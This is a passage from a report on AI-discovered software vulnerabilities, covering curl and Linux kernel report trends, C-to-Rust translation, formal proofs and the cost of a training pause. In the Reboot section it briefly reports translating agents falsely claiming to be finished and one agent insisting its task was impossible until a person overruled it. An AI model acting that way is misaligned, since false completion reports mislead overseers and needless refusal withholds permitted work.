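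When people find fewer flaws, the supply may not be running out, because their current methods may have reached their limit. The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, for example, was in its code for TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. In *The day after the zero-days*, Provos (2026) recalls adding that code in November 1998, with a mistake in how it compared signed integers. The flaw was therefore more than seven years old when Ozment and Schechter published, and it remained for almost twenty more years.

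Bruce Schneier asked in a 2014 essay for *The Atlantic* whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. The essay was about whether American government hackers should fix the holes they find or exploit them. The security researcher Dan Geer discussed the same question at the Black Hat security conference that August. If flaws are sparse, fixing one probably takes it away from a rival who has found it or soon would, but if they are plentiful, the rival can just use another.

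### How often two people find the same flaw

The RAND Corporation's 2017 estimate, that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year, fits plentiful flaws better. If that rate stayed constant, others would find only about a quarter of them within five years:

1 − (1 − 0.057)⁵ ≈ 0.25

An attacker who kept a flaw secret could therefore usually rely on it for years, however busy defenders were elsewhere in the code.

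AI agents seem to have changed this. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle reports on the Linux kernel's security list, said the list used to receive two or three reports a week (quoted in Willison, 2026). By early 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct. Every day, different people reported the same bugs, which Tarreau said had never happened before. According to *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026), this is why the kernel's developers treat bugs found with AI as public, since secrecy would only delay the fix.

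Duplicates could mean that few flaws are left. Biologists use similar reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch:

estimated total = (first catch × second catch) ÷ fish caught both times

The gateway study by Galea Curmi and Wilde gives a way to try this on software. GLM-5.3 found 121 flaws in an average run and 160 across two runs, so about 82 flaws turned up both times:

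(121 × 121) ÷ 82 ≈ 179

By this estimate, GLM-5.3 had found 160 of about 179 flaws, but the other models found 105 more. A defender with only GLM-5.3 might have thought the program was nearly clean. The estimate was too low because the formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to catch, whereas two runs of one model tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. The duplicates on the kernel list are ambiguous for the same reason, since people who use similar models will often report the same bugs even if many others remain.

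Frequent duplicate discoveries make each fix more valuable, however many flaws there are in total. If a defender finds a flaw with a widely available model, an attacker using the same model would probably have found it too.

### Forecasts that the surge will pass

Some practitioners expect the current surge in discovered flaws, which they call the "vulnpocalypse", to end once defenders have searched existing code. Lbath and colleagues give the example of Heather Adkins, a Google security executive who published an outline of the surge's likely course in August 2026. They also cite a report from the Linux kernel's maintainers summit that October.

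ISRG, the non-profit behind the Let's Encrypt certificate service, reasons that if a program has X vulnerabilities, fixing one leaves X − 1. It expects Firefox and much of the most important software to have drastically fewer vulnerabilities at the end of 2026 than at the start. It doubts that anyone could tell when a program had reached zero, or keep it there, because any change, including a security fix, can add a flaw. It also expects most projects to miss out on this reduction because they lack the means or the motivation to use AI.

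Subtracting one for each fix gives the number of flaws left only if the starting number, X, is known. An estimate of X for Firefox based on the 22 vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 found would have been far too low, because the next search found another 271.

Lbath and colleagues sketch how a passing surge might look. CVE records that credit an AI system grew 8.8-fold per year between July 2025 and September 2026. In their scenario, this growth slows until the number of new records peaks, at the time three practitioners expect the surge to end, and then halves every 10 to 24 months. They based the decline on what followed the introduction of fuzzing and audits. Two years after the peak, new records would still arrive at 19% to 50% of the peak rate. The scenario assumes a peak, so it can't show whether the surge will pass, but it suggests that even a passing surge could keep maintainers busy for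 years.

Alex Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, argues in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* that defenders are wrong to wait for things to return to normal. Nobody knows how many flaws a codebase contains, Gaynor says, so engineers tend to assume that people will keep finding them at the same rate. Fuzzing proved that assumption wrong when it became good enough to find flaws in almost any code that parses input, and AI has now done so again. A team that fixes flaws one by one until the reports slow down neglects its other work and only gets back to where it was before the surge. Gaynor would treat each flaw as evidence of a gap in the team's tools, and change the code so that whole classes of flaw can't recur.

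After two surprises, it is risky to assume that a program is safe because today's models have stopped finding flaws in it, though a third surprise isn't certain. If a third does come from a better model, a pause would delay it, and defenders could use the time to make the larger changes that Gaynor recommends.

### Repeated searches of curl

Stenberg (2026), in *Approaching zero bugs?*, proposed two signs that a project is running out of flaws. If tools had found nearly all the old flaws, newly reported vulnerabilities would mostly be in recent code, and developers would have fewer bugs to fix. Neither had happened in curl by April 30, 2026. Stenberg acknowledged that one project is weak evidence.

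His measure of age also reacts slowly, because it averages every vulnerability in curl's history. With 188 on record, ten brand-new ones would lower the average age by about 5%. The age of the vulnerabilities reported each month would show a change sooner.

People have since searched curl many more times:

| Date | Search or release | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 to May 2026 | Several AI tools | 200 to 300 bug fixes, including perhaps a dozen or more vulnerabilities |
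| May 2026 | One scan with Mythos Preview | About 20 bugs and one low-severity vulnerability |
| June 2026 | Version 8.21.0 | About 18 vulnerabilities fixed |
| September 2026 | Version 8.22.0 | 9 fixed |
| October 2026 | Version 8.23.0 | 22 fixed, one of high severity |
| November 2026 | Scan by Anthropic's OSS-Scanner | 45 claimed vulnerabilities, of which maintainers confirmed 5, all of low severity |

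Curl fixed about 49 vulnerabilities in the three releases after Stenberg wrote, in May, that new bugs were slowly becoming harder to find because earlier tools had already caught the easier ones. By mid-November the project had confirmed 81 in 2026, roughly a third of all those in its history. Some of these may have been in new code or reported before the May scan, but the scan still seems to have missed dozens of flaws that other people found with AI over the following months. The low count in September probably doesn't mean the flaws are running out, because curl's maintainers took July off from vulnerability reports.

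Few of the flaws are severe, however. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that before the one in October, curl had published only two high-severity vulnerabilities since 2021. Many of the recent reports depend on strange sequences of options that no real application is likely to use. Because libcurl, the library version of curl, has an almost unlimited number of such combinations, AI could keep finding trivial flaws after it has found nearly all the dangerous ones.

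Maintainers also decide what counts as a vulnerability. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg says curl has raised its threshold for low-severity flaws. It classed 80% of the November findings (36 of 45) as ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of reports earlier in the year. The stricter threshold explains some of that rise, and a shortage of serious flaws might explain some of the rest. But the October flaw turned up after more than a year of AI searches, so curl had not run out of serious ones. In October, Stenberg wrote that he saw no end to the reports and did not expect fewer of them within the next several months.

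### The Linux kernel and the public record

The Linux kernel has about 40 million lines of code, more than 200 times as many as curl, so a complete search takes much longer. *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the kernel's maintainers were overwhelmed. The kernel's broad rules for issuing CVE records inflate the count in the title.

Even so, some of those closest to the work think the supply is limited. Hacker News' *Significant Raise of Reports* quotes a participant who suspected that people were reporting bugs faster than developers were writing them, and so might be clearing a long backlog. A comment in LWN's *Significant raise of reports* (2026) predicts that "a huge mess that might last for a few years" will come first. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt for Linux Kernel* reports that in May Torvalds,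 who created Linux and still oversees the kernel, called the bugs found by AI "short-term pain" with long-term benefits.

Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that in November Torvalds suggested the worst of the flood of patches might be over. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) describes encouraging progress in reducing the kernel's bugs. These reports are more recent than any of the public data, but they are weak evidence. Torvalds was commenting on a test version that was unusually large, partly because he had left some code out of the previous one. The number of patches also depends on how much time people have to write and review them.

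The monthly number of CVE records was still rising at the end of October, so the public catalogue showed no sign of exhaustion. Lbath and colleagues also found that, among the flaws they could date, the share at least ten years old was 6 to 9 percentage points higher. If Stenberg's test is right, that share should fall as the supply runs out. However, the first thorough search with a new tool would find many old flaws whether the total was large or small. The records show that defenders are not close to finishing, but good tools have been widely available for less than a year, which is too short a time to rule out that they eventually could.

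### A worked example

A small model shows how much depends on the number of hidden flaws, and on how quickly defenders repair the ones they find. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws. Today's model can see 500 of them, and a better model would make the other 500 visible as well. Each year developers accidentally add 50 flaws, which today's model can see. Defenders then search once, find 30% of the flaws their model can see, and fix all of those. The number of visible flaws left after each search is

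0.7 × (visible flaws a year earlier + 50)

The number of flaws that today's model can find falls from 500 to 385, then 305, then 248 over three years. With the 500 hidden flaws it can't find, 748 remain. The better model can find all 1,000 flaws, and the number falls to 735, then 550, then 420 over the same period.

The table adds two variations. In one, defenders search four times a year and still fix everything they find. In the other, they can repair only 50 flaws a year, just enough to offset the new ones.

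| Pace of the work | Model that both sides use | Flaws left after three years | Flaws an attacker's model can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search a year | Today's | 748 | 248 |
| One search a year | Better | 420 | 420 |
| Four searches a year | Today's | 536 | 36 |
| Four searches a year | Better | 43 | 43 |
| 50 repairs a year | Today's | 1,000 | 500 |
| 50 repairs a year | Better | 1,000 | 1,000 |

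With one search a year, the better model leaves 328 fewer flaws in the program, but an attacker with the same model can find 172 more of those that remain. A pause that bound everyone would therefore leave the software with more flaws but, for those three years, less exposed to attackers who rely on AI. If attackers got the better model and defenders did not, the attackers could find all 748 flaws.

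Defenders who search and repair quickly gain much more from the better model. It leaves them with 43 flaws instead of 536, and an attacker with the same model can see only seven more flaws than before. Without it, these defenders can never get below 500, however often they search. Defenders who can make only 50 repairs a year gain nothing from the better model, which doubles the number of flaws an attacker can see.

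The model may make a pause look better than it is in one respect, because it assumes the hidden flaws are harmless until a better AI model arrives, although skilled people might find some of them anyway. It also assumes that every visible flaw is equally likely to be found. Real searches find the easy ones first, so later searches would find fewer than the model predicts.

If a pause ended after three years and everyone got the better model, attackers could find 748 flaws in the program if defenders had searched it once a year, compared with 1,000 if the better model had arrived at the start. If defenders had searched four times a year, attackers could find 536. If defenders had managed only 50 repairs a year, attackers could still find all 1,000.

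## Translating old code into memory-safe languages and proving code correct

Defenders could follow Gaynor's advice and remove a whole class of flaws at once instead of repairing them one at a time. If somebody rewrote `greet` in safe Rust, no name could overflow its buffer, even if nobody had noticed the unchecked copy in the original, so a stronger model released years later would have no overflow to find there.

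Roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Windows and Chrome are memory-safety flaws in C or C++ code, according to Wallach's 2026 talk *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*. Safe Rust prevents buffer overflows, the use of memory that a program has already freed, and confusion of one data type with another. Hurley (2024) reported that 52% of 172 critical open-source projects contained code without these protections.

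Translation would not remove logic bugs, in which a program breaks the rules it is supposed to follow without misusing memory. The wolfSSL flaw that let attackers forge certificates was a logic bug, and a faithful Rust translation would have kept it. Defenders would still need to search for flaws after translating everything. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best.

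### New code and old code

The best-known evidence for memory-safe languages comes from Android. Google reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of the platform's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, as its developers wrote more of the new code in memory-safe languages. An increase in other flaws can't explain much of this drop, because if the number of memory-safety flaws had stayed the same, other flaws would have had to become more than twelve times as common.

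This is strong evidence for writing new code in a safe language, but weaker evidence for translating old code. Google left most of its old C and C++ in place, though Wallach notes that it gradually rewrote sensitive parts. New code tends to contain more undiscovered flaws because users and researchers have had less time to find them, so a safe language probably prevents more flaws per line there. A translation also has to match the code it replaces, which people have tested for years, and any slip is a new bug. But AI agents keep finding serious flaws in code more than ten years old, so old code now looks less safe than it did when Google chose its strategy.

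Cost has been the main obstacle to rewriting old code in memory-safe languages. Wallach quotes an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. At that price, rewriting the 40 million lines of the Linux kernel would cost $40 billion.

### One function in three translations

The original `greet` takes one argument, `input`, which is a pointer holding the address in memory where the visitor's name begins. The programmer has to keep track of how long the name is, whether the memory still holds it, and which part of the program should free that memory, because a C pointer doesn't record any of this.

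The tool c2rust converts C by fixed rules. It would turn `greet` into roughly this:

```rust
pub unsafe extern "C" fn greet(input: *const c_char) {
    let mut name: [c_char; 16] = [0; 16];
    strcpy(name.as_mut_ptr(), input);
    printf(b"Hello, %s\n\0" as *const u8 as *const c_char,
           name.as_mut_ptr());
}
```

The `unsafe` keyword makes the Rust compiler allow operations it can't check. The function still calls C's `strcpy`, so a 40-letter name still overflows the buffer. The output is also hard to read. In Wallach's talk, a C program with a single `printf` statement becomes more than 30 lines.

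Safe Rust manages memory through ownership. Each value has one owner, and the program frees the memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value, but the compiler rejects a program if a borrow might outlast the owner, or if one part could change the value while another is reading it. A borrowed string or array also carries its length. To translate a C pointer, a person or a model has to work out whether it owns the memory, borrows it, or points into the middle of an array, and the C code often doesn't show which.

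A language model can usually infer it for a short function, and might write:

```rust
fn greet(name: &str) {
    println!("Hello, {name}");
}
```

Here `&str` means a borrowed piece of text. The function no longer copies the name, so there is no buffer to overflow. Wallach gives a similar example, a password check in C with an 8-byte buffer that an attacker could overflow to get in without the password. Google's Gemini correctly translated it into safe Rust and renamed the buffer `password`.

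But the C and Rust versions of `greet` treat some ordinary names differently. A Rust `&str` has to be valid UTF-8, the usual modern encoding for text. If a client sends José in an older encoding, the C server repeats the same bytes and the client displays them correctly. The Rust server has to replace the é, refuse the name or panic (stop in a controlled way). A panic doesn't let an attacker take over the server, but it can still make the server unavailable. Wallach attributes a Cloudflare outage in November 2025 to a panic in Rust code.

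A checked pipeline uses tests to catch such differences. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SACTOR*, describe one that would treat `greet` as follows:

1. The model translates `greet` into Rust that keeps the C interface and may use `unsafe`.
2. The pipeline links this version into the rest of the C server and runs the server's tests on the mixed program. If a test fails, the model receives the error and tries again.
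3. The model rewrites the function as idiomatic Rust, meaning safe code in the style that Rust programmers use.
4. The pipeline builds an adapter that lets the C server call the new version, and runs the tests again.

If one of the tests sends José in the older encoding, the pipeline rejects the `&str` version. The model might then treat the name as plain bytes:

```rust
fn greet(name: &[u8]) -> io::Result<()> {
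    let mut out = io::stdout();
    out.write_all(b"Hello, ")?;
    out.write_all(name)?;
    out.write_all(b"\n")
}
```

This version is memory-safe and also greets José correctly. If no test uses a name like José, the pipeline accepts the `&str` version, and the owner learns of the bug from a user.

### Why matching behaviour is the hardest part

The compiler can confirm that safe Rust is memory-safe, but not that the new program does the same job as the old one. Wallach considers it harder to get evidence of that than to translate the code. Old projects often have few tests, and the code may be the only description of what the program should do.

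In some cases the two versions shouldn't match. The rules of C don't define what happens when a name overflows the buffer, so the translator has to decide whether the Rust version prints a 40-letter name in full, cuts it short or rejects it. Other software may depend on that decision. The translator then has to persuade the project's maintainers to replace code they know with unfamiliar code, which Wallach calls a high bar.

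### DARPA's TRACTOR programme

Wallach manages TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust). Its goal is to translate old C automatically, with the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer, according to DARPA's *TRACTOR*. DARPA announced the programme in July 2024, and six teams began work in June 2025. Some rely mostly on machine learning and others mostly on the theory of programming languages.

One team from four universities received $5 million, as Barrett-Wilt (2025) reports in *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*. Another team, led by the company Galois, combines language models with rule-based analysis. It is also building a tool to verify that the C and Rust versions of a program behave alike, including when several parts of the program run at once, as Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* explains.

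MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the teams. Its first tests were tiny C programs, each written with or without a particular difficulty, and Wallach thought it too early to name winners from them. The second set has 80 projects of 150 to 3,000 lines that use memory in ways that are hard to translate. Intel's team published its results on this set in August 2026. Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, count a project as successful only if its translation passes every test:

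| Model | Without test feedback | With test feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73 of 80 | 75 of 80 |

Neither model was the strongest available by then, so translating small projects is close to routine when experts have written the tests. But some projects have only one test, and Intel evaluated its own tool, so the results can't be used to rank the six teams.

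Intel's tool translates one function, variable or data structure at a time, beginning with those that others depend on. Ordinary software selects the code shown to the model, and a line at the top of every file makes the compiler reject any `unsafe` code. Data structures cause the most trouble because a mistake in one can cause errors in every function that uses it later. In one C library, a field called `hash_table` is a pointer to data of an unspecified type, which can be determined only from a function elsewhere in the code. When the tool included that function in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the right type in all ten attempts.

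Most old projects lack tests as good as these, so the Intel researchers also had Mythos Preview write tests for 68 of the C libraries. These tests cost about $13 per library and exercised, on average, 88% of the branches in the code, meaning the points where a program can go one way or another. Translations guided by them did as well as those guided by the experts' tests. This removes part of the equivalence problem, at least for small libraries. None of the 68 had more than 3,500 lines, and Arvinte and Cornelius expect that codebases with millions of lines would need a more careful design.

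### Translations of larger programs

SACTOR was less successful at translating C into idiomatic Rust than into Rust that could still be unsafe. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 50 programs from *CRUST-Bench*, a collection of C projects with tests for their Rust translations. On average, SACTOR translated 85% of a program's functions into Rust that could still be unsafe. It completed this step for 32 programs and attempted idiomatic versions only for those. In these 32, it translated an average of 52% of the functions into idiomatic Rust, and it translated every function in 8 programs, or 16% of the original 50.

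Industrial code has given better results at a smaller scale. *EvoC2Rust* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested another method on six industrial projects with the Chinese company Huawei, and about 90% of tests on individual modules passed. Assembling modules into a working program is harder, because a change to one data structure can affect functions throughout the code.

*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called Reboot to translate interpreters, programs that run code in another language and often receive that code from strangers. Reboot first removes features from the C program until little is left. For example, the simplest version of mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, can only print a piece of text. Agents translate the simplest version of each interpreter into Rust, then restore the features in stages,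 with a complete program to test at each stage.

Other agents check the work, because the translating agents sometimes report that they have finished when they haven't. In the stage that added text searching to mujs, passing tests rose from 122 of 168 to all 168 over several attempts, without human help. On another program, an agent kept reporting that its task was impossible until a person overruled it.

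Intel's team has also tried translating a much larger program, the command-line example of libgit2, a library for working with the version-control system Git. Opus 4.6 translated it without using the project's tests, because the researchers wanted to see how hard it would be for a person to repair the result. The new version compiled, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately. The model had compared the addresses of two pieces of data instead of their contents. It had also left some file functions as empty placeholders, which compile but do nothing. One developer, guiding another model, Sonnet 4.6, fixed these problems with eight hours of work and $6.50 in fees.

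| Translation | Lines of C | Evidence that behaviour matches | Unsafe code left |
|---|---|---|---|
| libgit2 command-line example (Arvinte and Cornelius) | 112,000 | After repair, a benchmark script ran and `git blame` gave identical output on Git's own code | None |
| Six interpreters (Reboot) | 6,000 to 23,000 each | All supplied tests passed, and 62 to 92% of tests the agents had never seen | None |
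| libogg, a media library (SACTOR, with GPT-5) | 77 functions | All functions passed in the first step, 78% in idiomatic form | Possibly in the other 22% |

The gap between results on supplied and unseen tests matters most to a program's owner. Reboot's agents could keep working until they passed every test they were given, yet the finished interpreters failed between 8% and 38% of the unseen tests. An owner who adopted such a translation would replace memory flaws with other kinds of errors. That might be a good trade for software that handles hostile input, but users would notice the new errors sooner than the absence of memory flaws.

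The security gain does seem real. Reboot put 20 old vulnerabilities back into mujs before translating it, and the memory flaws among them disappeared in the Rust version. Most of the translated interpreters ran 1.28 to 1.51 times slower than the C versions, a slowdown some owners would not accept.

Fees for the libgit2 translation came to about $2,500, or just over 2 cents a line. Reboot cost $460 to $1,780 per interpreter, or 2 to 30 cents a line. Both are thousands of times below the $1,000 a line that Wallach quotes. Testing, review and persuading people to use the result probably now make up most of the cost of a rewrite.

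Some old code can't become fully safe Rust. Firmware has to control hardware directly, which Rust's compiler can't check, and some devices don't support Rust at all. Unsafe code accounts for about two thirds of vulnerabilities in the Rust ecosystem, according to a presentation by Lean (2026), the project behind a programming language for writing proofs. A Google team is building a tool that lets AI agents write unsafe Rust together with a proof that it is sound.

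### Proofs that a program can't crash

Formal verification aims to cover every possible input, whereas a test covers only one. Somebody writes a specification, which states precisely what the code must do, and a proof that the code meets it. A small program called a proof checker then confirms each step of the proof. This used to take a great deal of work. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) recounts that experts needed years to verify seL4, an operating system kernel with only 8,700 lines of C.

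In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026)). Claude turned 239 of the libraries' existing fuzzing adapters into specifications and proved that, for every input under 64 MB, the program ends normally. These proofs rule out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed internal checks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

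A fuzzer might never try a name of exactly 16 letters, so it could miss the mistake in the repair that rejected only longer names. A proof would have to cover that length, so it would fail, and the failure would lead Claude to the mistake. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs this way that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML.

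The proofs are about the compiled program, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. They total about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a typical program of 18,000 machine instructions. A proof checker verifies them, so nobody has to read them, but a maintainer still has to read the fixes.

### What the proofs leave out

The proofs don't cover inputs of 64 MB or more, and some flaws appear only on inputs that large. For example, a 32-bit counter can count about 4 billion bytes before it starts again from zero, so a program might fail only on a file larger than 4 GB. Most documents and network messages are far smaller, so the choice of entry points is a more serious limit. In the greeting server, a proof for an adapter that calls `greet` would not cover the overflow in `farewell`.

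The proofs also assume a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, but most servers use x86 processors, which run different machine code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published proof about a complete Linux program of this kind on 64-bit x86. Frontier models wrote the proof with expert guidance. The x86 instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V, so extending the 239 proofs to ordinary servers will take more work.

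A program that never crashes can still give the wrong answer. In one case, Claude went beyond ruling out crashes and proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. Such proofs need a specification for each program, and it is easy to make mistakes when writing one.

Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, describe a system that had to formalise the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The system declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the condition is never met and the false claim becomes provable. They also cite a test in which frontier models wrote formal descriptions of real systems. Nearly all the descriptions had correct syntax, but they matched the code only about 46% of the time. Anthropic's no-crash proofs avoid most of this risk, because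 they deal with the machine code itself and "doesn't crash" means much the same for every library.

Verified code can also fail where it meets unverified code. lean-zip is a compression program whose core has a proof of correctness in Lean. A tester used Claude to help run it 105 million times and found no memory errors in the program's own code, according to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). The tester did find two bugs, both outside the proofs. One was in the unverified code that reads a ZIP file's headers, as kirancodes.me explains. A 156-byte file whose header listed a size of several exabytes could make the program run out of memory and crash. The other was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that all Lean programs use.

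Neither bug undermines the proofs, and a program with only two bugs, both outside what was proved, is much safer than most. But Keles (2026) rightly warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things when they call a system formally verified. An owner needs to know which parts the proof covers and what it assumes about the rest.

Some organisations now combine a memory-safe language with proof. Microsoft writes new algorithms for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure, in safe Rust and proves in Lean that they follow the published standards, according to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*. In August 2026, Runtime Verification proved that part of Binder, an Android component on three billion devices, never panics while reading any data an app sends.

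### How far the progress depends on better models

Translation has improved considerably with better models. With the same pipeline, SACTOR produced idiomatic versions of 53% of libogg's functions using GPT-4o and 78% using GPT-5. On the Lincoln Laboratory projects, Sonnet 4.6 did better without test feedback than GPT-5.4 with it. The gain on libogg looks larger than the gains from newer models in patching, but libogg is a single library, and GPT-5 came out more than a year after GPT-4o.

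Better checks have helped too, especially with weaker models. On *CRUST-Bench*, OpenAI's 2024 model o1 solved 15% of the tasks at first and 37% when given compiler errors and failed tests. Reboot's method of removing and restoring features raised the pass rate on unseen tests by 6 to 20%. Developers could continue this sort of work during a pause.

Progress in proving code correct has been faster, but its causes are harder to identify. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an earlier test, found that Claude Code could complete many difficult steps but needed an expert to manage the project. By October 2026, Claude was proving properties of more than a hundred libraries. Nobody has published a comparison of old and new models on the same software proofs, so we don't know how much of that progress came from better models.

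A project in mathematics suggests that the harness accounts for some of it. Anthropic's agents, using a model roughly on par with Claude Fable 5.1, wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean, according to SiliconANGLE. Anthropic reports that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the work and stopped cooperating well. They succeeded after the researchers moved them to a platform that recorded which statements still needed a proof.

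A better model would still bring results more directly in proof than in patching. More patches give maintainers more to review, but a computer checks proofs, so people need to review only the specification and the assumptions. Translation is in between, because the compiler checks memory safety but people have to judge whether the behaviour is right. If training stopped, hiring reviewers would therefore make up less of the loss in proof and translation than in patching.

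That loss would mostly affect harder projects, and defenders still have easier ones to do with existing models. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which translated and repaired the libgit2 example, are no longer Anthropic's best models. Wallach suggests starting with parsers, the code that reads files and messages from outside, because hand-written parsers in C and C++ are arguably the source of 80% of CVE records. Many of these parsers are no larger than the interpreters that Reboot translated. Replacing them mainly requires good tests and maintainers willing to switch.

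Willingness to adopt these methods may grow more slowly than the technology improves. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists lack of adoption as one of three main reasons why verified code is rare, along with cost and missing tools. Old languages such as COBOL may also lack the precise mathematical definition that a proof needs. There is already good evidence for choosing safer designs. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed defences against AI-discovered flaws and found that established secure design practices had the strongest support, while defences built on language models had been measured least.

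Existing models have not reliably translated programs with millions of lines and few tests, or proved that complex code gives the right answers, so a pause would probably delay this work more than it would delay patching. Better harnesses might partly make up for the models' limits, as they did for Fermat's Last Theorem, but the agents working on that theorem had a precise statement to prove, which most old software lacks.

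## How much hardening a pause would postpone

A halt on training would delay large translations and difficult proofs, but most of the hardening due over the next year or two is ordinary searching, patching and installing. An overall estimate has to weight each kind of work, and nobody has measured the weights. Several numbers below are therefore guesses, marked as such, and readers who disagree with one can replace it and recalculate the estimate.

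### Five parts of future hardening

The estimate counts each flaw once, under the step that is holding it up today, whether discovery, repair or installation. Every flaw has to go through all three steps, so adding up the work at each would count it three times. For each step, the estimate requires the share of a year's work that would be delayed if defenders' models were six months less advanced than they would otherwise have been. Six months is the average gap during a 12-month halt, because the gap grows from zero to a year.

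Many flaws remain only because nobody has searched the code with an existing model. Defenders could keep finding these during a pause, but they would miss some of the gains in precision and savings that newer models would bring. Lbath and colleagues project that the cost of a confirmed finding will soon be falling 4.7-fold a year. At that rate, a finding that costs $100 would cost about $21 a year later. A pause would slow that fall but not stop it, since cheaper chips and more efficient software also contribute. Searching is already a small part of the cost of a fix, so a reasonable guess is that a pause would delay 5 to 20% of this work.

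Other flaws are too hard for present models to find. AI would not find them until training resumed, though skilled people would find a few in the meantime, so a pause would delay 70 to 100% of the work on these flaws.

A third group of flaws is known but has no released patch. During a pause, people would still write, review and release patches with the help of current models. They would not have newer models that write better patches, which would help most with complex flaws. A pause would therefore postpone, as a guess, 5 to 25% of the patching in this group.

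Some fixes already exist, but the owners of the machines haven't installed them. We guess that a pause would postpone only 0 to 5% of this work. It could postpone some because future agents might test updates more reliably and so persuade cautious owners to install them sooner.

The last part of hardening is rewriting code and proving it correct. During a pause, teams could continue this work on small parsers and libraries, but most work on programs with millions of lines and few tests would be delayed. A pause might postpone 30 to 60% of the rewriting and proof work overall, though this range is a guess.

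| What is holding up the work | Share of next year's hardening (guess) | Share of it that would wait (guess) | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has searched with present models | 30% | 5–20% | 1.5–6% |
| Present models can't find the flaw | 10% | 70–100% | 7–10% |
| People have yet to release a patch | 25% | 5–25% | 1.3–6.3% |
| Owners have yet to install the fix | 30% | 0–5% | 0–1.5% |
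| Rewriting and proof are unfinished | 5% | 30–60% | 1.5–3% |
| Total | 100% | | 11–27% |

On these guesses, a 12-month halt would postpone 11 to 27% of the year's hardening, or 1.4 to 3.2 months' worth.

The result depends mostly on how many flaws are beyond present models. A reader who accepts the lost-tools argument might assign 30% of the year's work to those flaws, 15% to rewriting, 20% to unsearched code, 20% to unpatched flaws and 15% to installation. The total postponed then rises to between 28% and 49%. A reader who accepts the backlog argument might assign 3% to flaws beyond present models, 2% to rewriting, 15% to unsearched code, 35% to unpatched flaws and 45% to installation, which gives a total of 5% to 18%. Even the first reader should expect more than half of the year's work to go ahead.

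### Working through a backlog

Anthropic's dashboard gives a rough idea of how long people could stay busy with flaws they already know about. The number of reported flaws with a patch rose from 97 on May 22 to 629 on November 2, 2026, which left 4,458 open:

(629 − 97) ÷ 5.4 months ≈ 99 fixes a month

4,458 ÷ 99 ≈ 45 months

The pace of fixes hardly changed over that time. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded 421 fixes as of the dashboard's late-August update. Maintainers had therefore fixed about 103 flaws a month until then, compared with about 93 a month afterwards. By Garrity's figures, roughly 2,500 findings had reached maintainers by late August, and that total about doubled in the ten weeks to November. Anthropic also released stronger models over the summer, but the pace of fixes did not visibly increase. Many of the newer reports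 had been open for only a few weeks, though, and some of those flaws may still be fixed.

Some open reports may need no fix at all. Maintainers received more than two thirds of them directly, without an outside firm's review. Maintainers also take a milder view of severity than Claude does. Among findings that both had rated, Garrity found that Claude called 91.5% high or critical and maintainers only 51.3%. A project that fixed only serious flaws might therefore have about half as much to do. The table shows how many months the open reports would last under different assumptions, all of them guesses except the pace of 99:

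| Fixes a month | Every open report needs a fix | Three quarters do | Half do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89 | 67 | 45 |
| 99 | 45 | 34 | 23 |
| 200 | 22 | 17 | 11 |
| 400 | 11 | 8 | 6 |

Even if no new reports arrived, maintainers would still have a backlog after a 12-month halt in eight of the twelve cases, and after 24 months in five.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. About 650 new reports arrive each month, so at present rates the queue grows by about 550 a month and never clears. The open reports are also spread across hundreds of projects, about seven each on average, and a project with paid staff might clear its share in a week while an abandoned one never does. The dashboard covers only one company's findings.

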